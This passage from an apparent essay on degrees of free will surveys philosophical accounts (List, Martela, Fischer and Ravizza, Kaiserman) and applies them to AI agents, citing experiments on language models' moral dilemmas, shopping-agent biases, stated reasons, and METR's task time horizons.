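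A chess program does poorly on this list. It searches for and compares moves, but its only motive is to win, and it does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. A language-model agent is harder to describe. It may have to reconcile a user's request with its developer's standing instructions and with tendencies acquired in training, which looks like several sources of motivation. Those tendencies usually stay fixed while it works, but notes it writes for itself can change its later behavior.

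Each of the five differences listed above is roughly a matter of yes or no, so together they allow 32 combinations, which don't by themselves form a scale. We could call one agent freer than another if it has every feature the other has and at least one more. That gives a partial order, in which an agent that can revise its motives but derives them all from one goal ranks neither above nor below an agent with many fixed motives.

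To get degrees of freedom from Sloman's list of differences between agents, we have to judge which side of each difference is freer, a judgement he thought we could do without. For some differences, the answer isn't obvious. An agent that responds to other people's approval can learn from their criticism, but a flatterer can also manipulate it. An agent with several independent motives avoids single-mindedness but is exposed to inner conflict. The list is still a good set of questions to ask about a machine.

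### List's three conditions and the test by explanation

Christian List keeps the question that Sloman wanted to drop, whether a system has free will, and sets three conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker does not.

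Dennett sometimes dropped the requirement that a free agent have alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. We still regard Luther's stand as free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List finds alternatives in a deterministic computer by describing it at a higher level. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, but a description of what the system believes and wants leaves out most of that detail, so it may fit several. On his view, these are real alternatives for the system as an agent. An incompatibilist will object that this merely ignores the facts that determine the next step, and that a tossed coin also has "alternatives" if we leave out enough about the toss. List can answer that a coin fails the condition of intentional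 agency, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks an agent's alternatives should be open at the physical level too.

List's account of control uses two conditional claims. Suppose a language-model agent edits a file because it intends to fix a bug. Its intention makes the difference if the agent would not have edited the file without that intention, and would still have edited it in other similar circumstances in which it had the intention. If the intention leads to the edit only under one exact wording of the instructions, the second claim is false. One could turn this account into a measure by counting the variations in circumstances under which the link between intention and action holds, though List doesn't do so.

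To judge whether a machine meets the conditions, List looks at how we explain what it does. If the best explanation treats the system as an agent that chooses among options and controls the result, we have good reason to think that it is one. He compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett sometimes said that being usefully predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being an agent, whereas List treats the success of explanations in terms of agency only as evidence that the system is an agent.

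A system usually meets either all of the conditions or none of them on this test. To explain why a woman voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that she could have voted for others, evaluated them against her goals and chose on that basis. List infers that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its intentions has already assumed that it had alternatives.

The test has become less strict over time. In a 2024 draft, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent. In the later version, List asks for good explanatory reasons to take that view, and says in discussing the chess program that the agent explanation must be clearly superior to its rivals. A system could pass one version and fail another. For example, engineers might find a trading program much easier to explain by its goals, even though they could explain it without them.

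The test also depends on what we can explain, since List suggests that a system may qualify if it is so complex that other kinds of explanation are infeasible in practice. But researchers are getting better at tracing what happens inside neural networks, and it would be odd if their progress took away a system's free will. List can reply that only our evidence would change. In that case complexity is weak evidence, since the weather is also too complex to predict from its smallest parts and nobody thinks it makes choices. The evidence for agency is that explaining the system by its goals works well, whether or not other explanations fail.

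List allows that systems which meet his conditions for free will can differ in the richness of their agency, their scope for choice and their control. He also places the capacity to take initiatives on a continuum that depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. He concludes that judgements of free will "may thus come in degrees".

This sentence can mean that some systems have more free will than others, or only that we have better grounds for ascribing it to some than to others. The surrounding passage suggests that List means the first, but he gives no measure of richness, scope or control and no way of combining them, so his proposal sets a threshold for free will without measuring how much the systems above it have. Other critics reject the threshold itself. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, cites evidence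 that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious, whereas List treats consciousness as a separate matter.

### Martela on Voyager and a fictional drone

List did not try to settle whether any existing AI system has free will, but the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela tried to do so in a 2025 paper, using List's conditions and Dennett's intentional stance (abstract in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025). Martela argued that language-model agents have what he called functional free will, which a system has if we can understand and predict its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. He set aside physical free will, which would require a system's intentions to alter physical chains of cause and effect, and did not claim that these agents are conscious.

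Martela's two cases are Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone that he invented. Agents like Voyager set their own goals, break them into concrete plans and adjust their tactics based on the results. Martela argued that the only viable way to explain the behavior of either Voyager or Spitenik is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

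Voyager is better evidence than Spitenik. People can predict Voyager's next move much better by considering what it is trying to build than by examining billions of numbers in a neural network. But a programmer can also explain much of its behavior by describing the loop that gets a task from the model, runs the result and sends back the outcome, so calling an explanation based on goals the "only viable" one seems too strong. Martela decided what Spitenik does, so the example shows at most what would follow if such a drone existed.

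List broadly agrees with Martela but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will. He worries it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. In List's view, free will belongs only to agents as agents, so a person has no further "physical" free will that Voyager lacks.

Martela's test for free will is pass-or-fail, and both a person and Voyager pass. Separately, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, Martela holds that AI agents may have less freedom over their overarching purposes than humans do, but that this is a difference of degree, not of kind. A person can leave a career or a religion after years of doubt, while an agent that chooses its own tasks in Minecraft can only choose tasks within the game.

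That contrast makes it plausible that humans have more of this freedom, but it doesn't show that the difference is one of degree. To show that, Martela would need intermediate cases, such as agents that revise some of their standing purposes for reasons and leave others alone, and a account of what counts as a larger revision. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he remarks that AI "is getting closer and closer to being an adult", which expresses a ranking vividly but doesn't explain how to measure it.

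Martela also told ScienceBlog that the more freedom we give AI, the more it needs a moral compass from the start. His advice is sensible whether "freedom" means permission to act or capacity for free will, because an agent with wide permissions and poor judgement is dangerous even if it has little free will. He doesn't think free will in a machine excuses its makers. He told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that we may blame a dog for attacking a child while still holding its owner responsible.

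### Porter's spectrum

In *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), Morgan Porter tried to support a scale of free will with an experiment. Porter took the idea of a spectrum of agency from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and defined free will by capacities such as rational deliberation, acting consistently with one's values and adjusting decisions in response to reasons. Porter then gave moral dilemmas to four language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus. Porter set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always pick its most probable next word, so that randomness could not explain the answers.

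In the opening dilemma, a self-driving car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Each of the four models rated both outcomes from -100 to +100 and chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter told each model that the passenger was its mother, all four saved her. Porter then asked how many pedestrians it would take for the model to change its decision. The answers were 3 for o1-preview, 5 for Claude Opus, 8 for ChatGPT-4 and 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When friends pleaded with the model and passed moral judgement on its decision, these numbers rose to 5, 30, 10 and 500 respectively.

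Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions, look for inconsistencies and describe any cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values. All four reported inconsistencies. Three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions, and two proposed revising their moral framework. Porter took this as evidence that the models deliberate and respond to reasons.

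The models changed their answers when the story changed, but this is weak evidence, because Porter would have counted the hypothesis as false only if the decisions had stayed the same. Almost any system that takes account of its instructions would pass that test. The jump from 20 pedestrians to 500 was a response to social pressure, which the models themselves later said had influenced them unduly. We would hardly credit a person with self-control if she let 480 more strangers die because her friends were watching.

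Asking the models to look for inconsistencies also encouraged them to find some, and a model's writing about discomfort does not show that it feels any. The models have no mothers, so they were giving opinions about an imaginary case, and their answers affected no one. Porter acknowledges that the sample of models and dilemmas was small. The paper also describes the two options inconsistently, since the passenger dies under option A in the procedure and under option B in the results.

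Porter then grades a smart thermostat, a language model, a dog and a human. The language model, like the human, gets "high" for responding to reasons, consistency with its values, deliberation and self-evaluation, but it gets only "medium" for autonomy. The dog also gets "medium" for autonomy but scores lower than the language model on the rest. The overall grades for moral agency are none for the thermostat, low for the dog, medium for the language model and high for the human.

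The experiment can't support this ranking, because it tested no thermostats, dogs or people. The grades are Porter's judgements, and the paper gives no rule for combining the five grades into an overall one. The grades also concern moral agency, which List separates from free will, so even a correct ranking of moral agency might be a poor ranking of free will.

### Where the proposals place the five systems

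These authors disagree most clearly about the chess program. McCarthy gives it a little free will because it compares the consequences of its moves, and List gives it none because we can explain it equally well without mentioning choice. In the table below, "own" marks a placement that the author made, and "inferred" marks one that follows more or less closely from the author's criteria. Porter's grades are for moral agency, and the thermostat in that study is a smart one.

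| System | McCarthy | Sloman | List | Martela | Porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None (inferred) | Has almost none of the listed features (inferred) | None (own) | None (inferred) | None (own) |
| Chess program | Minimal (own) | Compares moves but has a single goal (inferred) | None (own) | None (inferred) | Between thermostat and language model (inferred) |
| Chatbot | Some, when it compares the consequences of options (inferred) | A mixture of features, with no overall place (inferred) | Possible, but unsettled (inferred) | Unsettled, since his argument concerns agents (inferred) | Medium (own) |
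| Language-model agent | More than a chess program, if it also reasons about its set of options (inferred) | A different mixture, with no overall place (inferred) | Possible, with richness varying by system (inferred) | Has functional free will, with less freedom over its purposes than a human (own) | At least medium (inferred) |
| Adult human | A lot (own) | Has most of the listed features (inferred) | Has free will (own) | Has functional free will, with more freedom over purposes (own) | High (own) |

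## Measuring freedom by sensitivity to reasons

A travel-booking agent might book a flight with a forty-minute connection even though the traveller's profile mentions a wheelchair. The agent may not have recognised the wheelchair as a reason against a short connection, or it may have written down the problem and booked the flight anyway. Philosophers who measure control by sensitivity to reasons treat these as separate failures. Most of them write about people's degrees of responsibility, which they take to depend on degrees of control.

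### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the ability to act on them. As Coates and Swenson (2012) explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. An agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand, and some of the reasons must be moral. Suppose Eric thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees no objection to paying $1,001 or $5,000. He recognises a reason not to pay $1,000 but doesn't understand that it also applies to higher prices. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

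Fischer and Ravizza test whether an agent responds to reasons by considering only cases where the same kind of process that produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, is at work. A compulsive gambler who could leave the table only after a cure would not count as reactive, because the cure would change that process. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions set a minimum for responsibility, and they thought that blameworthiness comes in degrees but responsibility does not. Coates and Swenson think responsibility comes in degrees too, and they use receptivity and reactivity to build a scale for it.

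In the main example, Marcia promises to collect you from the airport but doesn't come because she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Both know they ought to go, and both would leave home if the building caught fire or a credible caller offered them a million dollars to go out. Both therefore meet the minimum for reactivity, but Thomas seems more to blame.

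Coates and Swenson explain the difference with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Two worlds are near each other if they differ little in the respects that matter. A world with one more blade of grass is very near ours, while a world in which gravity briefly fails is distant. They propose that an agent is more responsible if the closest world in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and acts on it, is nearer to the actual world. Thomas might have gone to the airport if the television schedule had been slightly different, whereas it would have taken something like a fire to move Marcia.

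People also differ in receptivity. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Both would have stopped if they had noticed the security cameras, so they are about equally reactive. Coates and Swenson still think Alexandra is less responsible, because young teenagers recognise a narrower range of reasons and apply moral reasons less consistently. A booking agent could have a similar weakness if it responded perfectly to prices and meeting times but never to a passenger's health.

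Coates and Swenson admit they can't give a complete account of nearness. Counting the differences between two worlds is not enough, because some differences matter more than others. Their proposal therefore supports the judgement that Thomas is more reactive than Marcia, but we can't use it to measure by how much.

### Two counterfactual measures

Distance alone can be misleading. Kaiserman points out that if someone loves cake, the worlds in which she chooses not to eat it may be far away, but it doesn't follow that she is less able to refuse a slice. He distinguishes two ways of measuring how close someone comes to meeting the condition "if she had wanted otherwise, she would have chosen otherwise", and notes that the same options arise for sensitivity to reasons.

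One option is a ratio of distances:

degree = (distance to the nearest world with a reason to do otherwise) ÷ (distance to the nearest world with such a reason in which the agent acts on it)

The ratio is 1 if the agent would act on the nearest such reason, and it approaches 0 as the nearest reason she would act on gets farther away. Marcia and Thomas already have sufficient reason to go to the airport, so for them "a reason" has to mean an additional reason. Otherwise the numerator would be zero, and both would score zero.

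The other option is a fraction:

degree = (number of nearby worlds with a reason to do otherwise in which the agent acts on it) ÷ (number of nearby worlds with such a reason)

These measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose that a travel-booking agent has booked a 7 a.m. flight, and testers write 100 altered versions of the task, each adding a sufficient reason to book a different flight. They use the number of changed facts as a rough stand-in for distance, and write ten versions at each distance from 1 to 10. A version at distance 1 might move a single meeting in the traveller's calendar, while a version at distance 10 might include a strike that changes ten timetable entries.

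System A responds only to prices. It changes its booking in 20 of the 100 versions, including one at distance 1. System B overlooks isolated changes, but it changes its booking in the 70 versions where at least four facts are different.

| System | Nearest reason | Nearest reason acted on | Ratio | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7 |

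System A scores as freer on the ratio, and System B on the fraction. The fraction seems the better guide here, because System A's perfect ratio comes from a single success. But the fraction depends on which versions the testers write. If 80 of the 100 had concerned prices, System A would have done better on both measures.

One of Kaiserman's examples shows how easily an accident can bring a world closer. Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake that Becky has poisoned. She came very close to telling him, so there is a nearby world in which he refuses the cake, but this makes no difference to his ability to keep to his diet. The ratio doesn't remove this problem. If the nearest further reason was at distance 2 and the nearest one he would have acted on was at distance 6, his ratio was one third. A warning about the poison at distance 1 raises the ratio to 1. The fraction would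 hardly change, because the warning adds only a few worlds to the total.

A system that changed its booking after every alteration, however trivial, would get the maximum score on both measures. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern would rule out such a system, but neither formula includes that requirement. Testers should therefore also make irrelevant alterations, such as changing the colour of the airline's logo, and count any response to them against the system.

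### Moore's measure and the inactive neuroscientist

In Kaiserman's reconstruction of the book *Mechanical Choices*, the philosopher of law Michael Moore measures an agent's ability to do otherwise by how strong a desire and how firm an intention she would have needed. A dieter who eats a slice of cake could have chosen to refuse it if a strong enough desire would have led her to choose that, and she could have acted otherwise if a firm enough intention would have led her to do so. She was well able to refuse if a slightly stronger wish to keep to the diet would have sufficed, but barely able if only an overwhelming wish would have.

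Moore says an intention has to be as firm as morality requires of that type of person, so ordinary fickleness is no excuse for an adult but may be one for a small child. Kaiserman finds this odd because it implies that we can't tell whether an addict is responsible for taking drugs until we know whether taking drugs is wrong.

A language model has no obvious strength of desire, but testers can make its instructions stronger or weaker. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how much a product's place on the page influenced an AI shopping agent. The advantage of being in the top row was 0.66 on the study's scale. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced this to 0.42, and also telling it to prioritise price turned it into a slight disadvantage. So the instruction to ignore position weakened an irrelevant influence without removing it. Instructions are not desires, so this is only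 roughly what Moore has in mind.

Kaiserman's main objection is that Moore's measure depends on things that play no part in the act. Suppose Alan eats the cake despite his diet and is highly responsible for doing so. Suppose also that a neuroscientist is secretly monitoring his brain, and would stimulate his neurons to make him choose the cake if she detected a strong desire to refuse it. He has no such desire, so she does nothing. With her there, no desire would have been strong enough to make him refuse, so Moore's measure implies that he had no ability to choose otherwise. Yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without her. The example follows a pattern that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969.

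The neuroscientist is also a problem for the nearest-world measures, because she makes the worlds in which Alan refuses the cake more distant. Coates and Swenson reply that we should compare only the chains of causes that lead to the act. The neuroscientist stays idle, so she is not part of such a chain and we can ignore her. Moore considers a similar repair, which holds Alan's own make-up fixed and ignores what an outsider would have done to it.

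Kaiserman responds by moving the idle mechanism inside Alan. Suppose Alan has a dormant compulsive disorder that would make him eat the cake if he badly wanted not to. In fact he eats it for ordinary reasons, and the disorder plays no role. Holding his make-up fixed no longer helps, because the disorder is part of it. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman argues that defenders of the ability to do otherwise can't escape Frankfurt's cases by choosing a different sense of "could have". He thinks Frankfurt's method can produce a counterexample to any sense whose definition leaves out facts about actual causes.

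An AI system could also contain an idle mechanism. Suppose a filter would replace any booking the agent made on another airline, but the agent has never tried to make one. If the testers leave the filter on, the agent will score 0 out of 100 on versions that call for another airline, even though the filter had nothing to do with the original booking. They can disconnect the filter and repeat the test, but it would be much harder to disconnect a dormant tendency that training had left in the neural network itself.

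### Reasons and their absences as causes

Kaiserman concludes that responsibility depends on what actually caused an act. In his view, one cause can contribute more to an event than another, though nothing can cause an event "a lot" or "a little". He compares this to co-writing a book, where one author may contribute far more than the other. He holds that some causes make an act free, and that an agent is responsible to the extent that these causes contributed to the act. If they contributed 40 per cent and other factors 60 per cent, the agent would be partly responsible, even though the act was fully caused.

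Kaiserman thinks the causes that make an act free are reasons for doing it and absences of reasons against it. He takes the idea that absences can be such causes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. For example, Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want some. Alan would have stopped if the cake had been poisoned, but Betty would have eaten it anyway, because she is pathologically unable to connect reasons about food with her other reasons. They act for the same reason, but the absence of poison is also a cause of Alan's act and not of Betty's, which is why Alan is more responsible.

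The account can also reduce the credit for good behaviour. A child turns down a marshmallow now to have two later, which is what she most wants. On Moore's view she is fully responsible, because she acts on her strongest desire. But she might have given in if there had been distractions or the marshmallow had been a different colour. Kaiserman would then call her only partly responsible, since she resisted partly by luck. Similarly, a booking agent might pick the right flight partly because it was at the top of the list.

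Whether an absence can cause anything is controversial, and Kaiserman expects Moore to resist the idea. It is also unclear how to identify these causes. Kaiserman cannot simply ask whether Alan would have eaten the cake if it had been poisoned. Alan would have, because the neuroscientist standing by would have overridden his wish to refuse, so this test would imply that the absence of poison was not a cause of his eating and that he was no more sensitive to reasons than Betty. Kaiserman instead favours the view that causes are events that together were just enough, in the circumstances, to bring about the effect, but he acknowledges that "enough" and "the circumstances" are hard to define.

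### Whether bad reasoning reduces freedom

Sehon links freedom to rationality more directly. He holds that behaviour is free to the extent that we can make rational sense of it by finding a worthwhile goal that it serves. Blushing usually serves no goal, and people would blush even if they had a reason not to. A heroin addict who injects himself before work is trying to satisfy an urge, so his act makes some sense, but very little if he would have done it despite almost any reason not to. A willing heroin addict is somewhat freer because her act fits her own judgement. She is still less free than a coffee drinker who would cut back if she learned that coffee was harming her.

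Sehon denies that explaining behaviour by its goals identifies its causes. Applying his account to an AI system would require a good explanation of what the system does and would do in slightly different circumstances, but no evidence about its inner workings. He also thinks that an agent needs a complex set of goals, which he calls "a life". The chess program, whose only goal is to win, would therefore probably not qualify as an agent, however rational its moves.

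Vervoort and Blusiewicz (2020), in *The CMT Model of Free Will*, propose that an act is free if nothing compels it and the agent consciously monitors it, meaning that another mental activity in the same brain keeps track of the act. People monitor their acts with the help of theories, defined broadly to include everyday assumptions and moral beliefs. On their account, an agent is freer when its theories are more adequate. They suggest that a computer would have to apply theories to real situations, and act accordingly, to come close to consciousness.

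Vervoort and Blusiewicz's main example is Trina, whose community has taught her that stealing from outsiders is praiseworthy. On her first day at school she happily steals from her classmates. According to Vervoort and Blusiewicz, Fischer and Ravizza must say that she steals of her own free will, since she may be reasoning in the ordinary way. Vervoort and Blusiewicz's own model implies that her freedom is limited, because she has been brainwashed and her moral theory is poor. The criticism may be unfair to Fischer and Ravizza, who do require an agent to recognize some moral reasons.

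Kaiserman disagrees that bad reasoning makes an act less free. He thinks the best version of his account uses reasons as they appear to the agent, given the agent's own evidence and values, so someone can be radically mistaken about morality and still be fully responsible. Coates and Swenson take a middle position, holding that a racist in the slaveholding American South was somewhat less responsible for his attitudes than a racist today, because his surroundings made him less aware of the reasons for treating people equally. But if he dulled his own awareness by repeatedly choosing hateful thoughts, his responsibility is not much reduced.

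This dispute affects how testers should score an AI's mistakes. Suppose a booking agent relies on an outdated timetable and carefully chooses the best flight in it. It has responded well to the reasons it had, so Kaiserman could give it full marks. Vervoort and Blusiewicz would presumably mark it down for its inadequate beliefs. Their ban on "programmed" compulsion is also hard to apply to a system whose tendencies all come from training, because they don't explain when training is more like Trina's brainwashing and when it is more like a good education.

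### What experiments on AI choices have found

AI systems are unusually good subjects for the counterfactual measures because testers can recreate a language model's situation almost exactly, with one fact changed. They can restore the same model and the same text, alter a sentence and compare the choices. Nobody can put Marcia back on her couch to run the same test on her.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 language models choose between two similar products on a shopping website. They altered the pages before the models read them. In more than 80,000 trials, they varied ratings, prices, the order of viewing and sales messages such as "This product is a best seller!". They also gave the main set of choices to 30 people.

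A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models more likely to choose a product, typically by 30 to 80 percentage points. For people, the increase was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. Cherep and colleagues describe the models as strongly biased choosers, but a strong response to ratings is not by itself a sign of low sensitivity to reasons. A rating is a reason to buy something, and a shopper who knows nothing about the user's tastes has little else to base a choice on.

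The order of viewing is a better test because it is irrelevant to which product is better. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had viewed that product first, and ratings had no significant effect on its choices. This model chose badly on any of the accounts. But only four of the 17 models showed a significant effect of order when the products could differ in both rating and price. Order affected most models' choices once the researchers made the ratings equal, though it may have served partly as a harmless tie-breaker in those cases.

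The models responded too crudely to the size of differences in price or rating. Modest advantages were enough to shift their choices, and larger ones added little. The models almost stopped following expert recommendations when the instructions said that the user distrusted experts, and followed them almost regardless of price and rating when the instructions said that the user valued experts highly. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the models reacted strongly to reasons but were less good at recognising how much each reason should count. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

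Whether a model can ignore irrelevant facts also depends on the task. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best models generally ignored them in simple inferences, such as concluding that Tweety flies from the facts that birds fly and Tweety is a bird. But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that irrelevant passages reduced accuracy on a graduate economics exam as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode. A single score for sensitivity to reasons would hide such differences between tasks.

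### Evidence about what caused a choice

Applying Kaiserman's account requires knowing which reasons contributed to a choice. The easiest way is to ask the model or read its reasoning. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that had favoured the smaller of two groups of people. When the prompt contained information meant to influence the choice, most of the sampled reasoning included a statement that this information had shaped the decision. But a stated reason may not have been the cause of the choice.

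In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such claims. Six small open models answered questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. For example, one model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked the question again, the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original answer. The models repeated their original choices in all 1,264 trials that repeated the question unchanged, so chance did not cause the switches.

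The results were mixed. In about 380 comparisons with three of the models, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. Three other models showed no clear difference, with 10 cases against 6. With six candidates instead of four, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Even a model that switches when given the missing fact might have first rejected the candidate for another reason.

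Researchers can get closer to the causes by changing a model's internal activity. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a feature, or pattern of internal activity, linked to step-by-step reasoning. Explicit requests to reason in steps activated the feature, and so did prompts such as "Think" and "Solve carefully". But stronger activation did not reliably make the answers more accurate. The researchers interpret the feature as a sign that the model is in a reasoning mode. The feature doesn't identify the particular reasons behind an answer.

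To test the booking agent, researchers would need to find the activity that represents the wheelchair or the short connection, suppress it and see whether the booking changes. To test whether the absence of a strike contributed to the choice, they could make the network represent a strike that isn't happening. Either change might activate a dormant mechanism that had no part in the original choice, which would make the result as misleading as a test of Alan with the neuroscientist watching.

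## How far ahead a system plans

Many reasons for acting concern future events. A booking agent, for example, avoids a forty-minute connection because the traveler might miss the second flight, weeks after the booking. A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions.

How far ahead a system plans is easy to confuse with several other quantities. Search depth is the number of steps a program examines ahead. A chess program and a robot arm might both look 20 moves ahead, but 20 chess moves can take an hour, while 20 arm movements can take a few seconds. Running time is how long a system operates, and a thermostat can run for thirty years without planning ahead. Memory concerns the past. The length of the tasks a system completes is more closely related, but someone can finish a huge jigsaw puzzle over a week without thinking beyond the next piece.

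Behaviour that has later benefits doesn't always come from foresight either. Young squirrels that have never seen a winter bury nuts in their first autumn, apparently by a routine like the beavers' dam-building. A person who stores food for the winter would stop if she learned she was about to move to the tropics. This suggests a test for foresight, much like the ones for sensitivity to reasons, in which we change a distant consequence, tell the system about the change and see whether it acts differently now.

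### Foresight and patience

An agent that foresees a harm can avoid it, and the earlier it foresees it, the more ways it usually has to do so. A driver who spots a traffic jam from thirty metres can only brake hard, but one who hears about it before setting out can take another road, leave later or catch the train. Dennett's Popperian creatures have this advantage if their forecasts are roughly right and they can act on them.

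An agent with foresight can also give up something now for something better later. Researchers who train systems by reward often represent this willingness with a discount factor *g*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by *g* to the power *t*. If a system receives a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, the total discounted value is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*)

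This total is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when *g* is 0.9 and 100 steps when *g* is 0.99. Suppose a system can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in 20 steps. When *g* is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.36, so the system takes the immediate reward. When *g* is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 2.45, so the system waits. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their value keeps shrinking with distance. When *g* is 0.9, a reward 10 steps away still has about 35 per cent of its value.

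A discount factor describes how much weight a system gives to later rewards, not how well it can predict them. A smoker may know what cigarettes do to lungs and still give the distant harm little weight. A trading program with a high discount factor gains little from it if its forecasts become worthless after three days. A low factor can also be reasonable. A system that values all future rewards equally but has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down after each step should use a factor of 0.9. Similarly, a person in a war zone who spends her wages immediately may be planning well.

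The steps also have to be converted into time. A hundred steps is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and over three months for a shop that sets its prices once a day. A language model normally has no explicit discount factor while it runs, so researchers have to use its performance or internal activity to infer how far ahead it plans.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure with "horizon" in its name comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an AI model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people.

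The method has three steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

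where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the human time at which the agent should succeed half the time. For example, if *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

In the 2025 results, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (emptysqua.re, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*). Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few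 tasks long enough to challenge the model.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For most of the new tasks, the time a person would need is an estimate, because few people will spend weeks on a test.

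METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, so none of these figures means that a model looks a week ahead. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite. A program that takes an engineer a day of careful planning might take a model very little if its training data included many similar programs.

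The time horizon is still some evidence of planning, because METR chooses tasks that don't split into independent pieces. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones. An agent that ignored the later effects of its repairs would probably fail many such tasks. It's unclear how many, though, because an agent can also make progress in debugging by remembering what it has tried and responding sensibly to the next fault.

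The time horizon is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The absolute numbers are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a given model has a horizon of 40 hours rather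 than 20.

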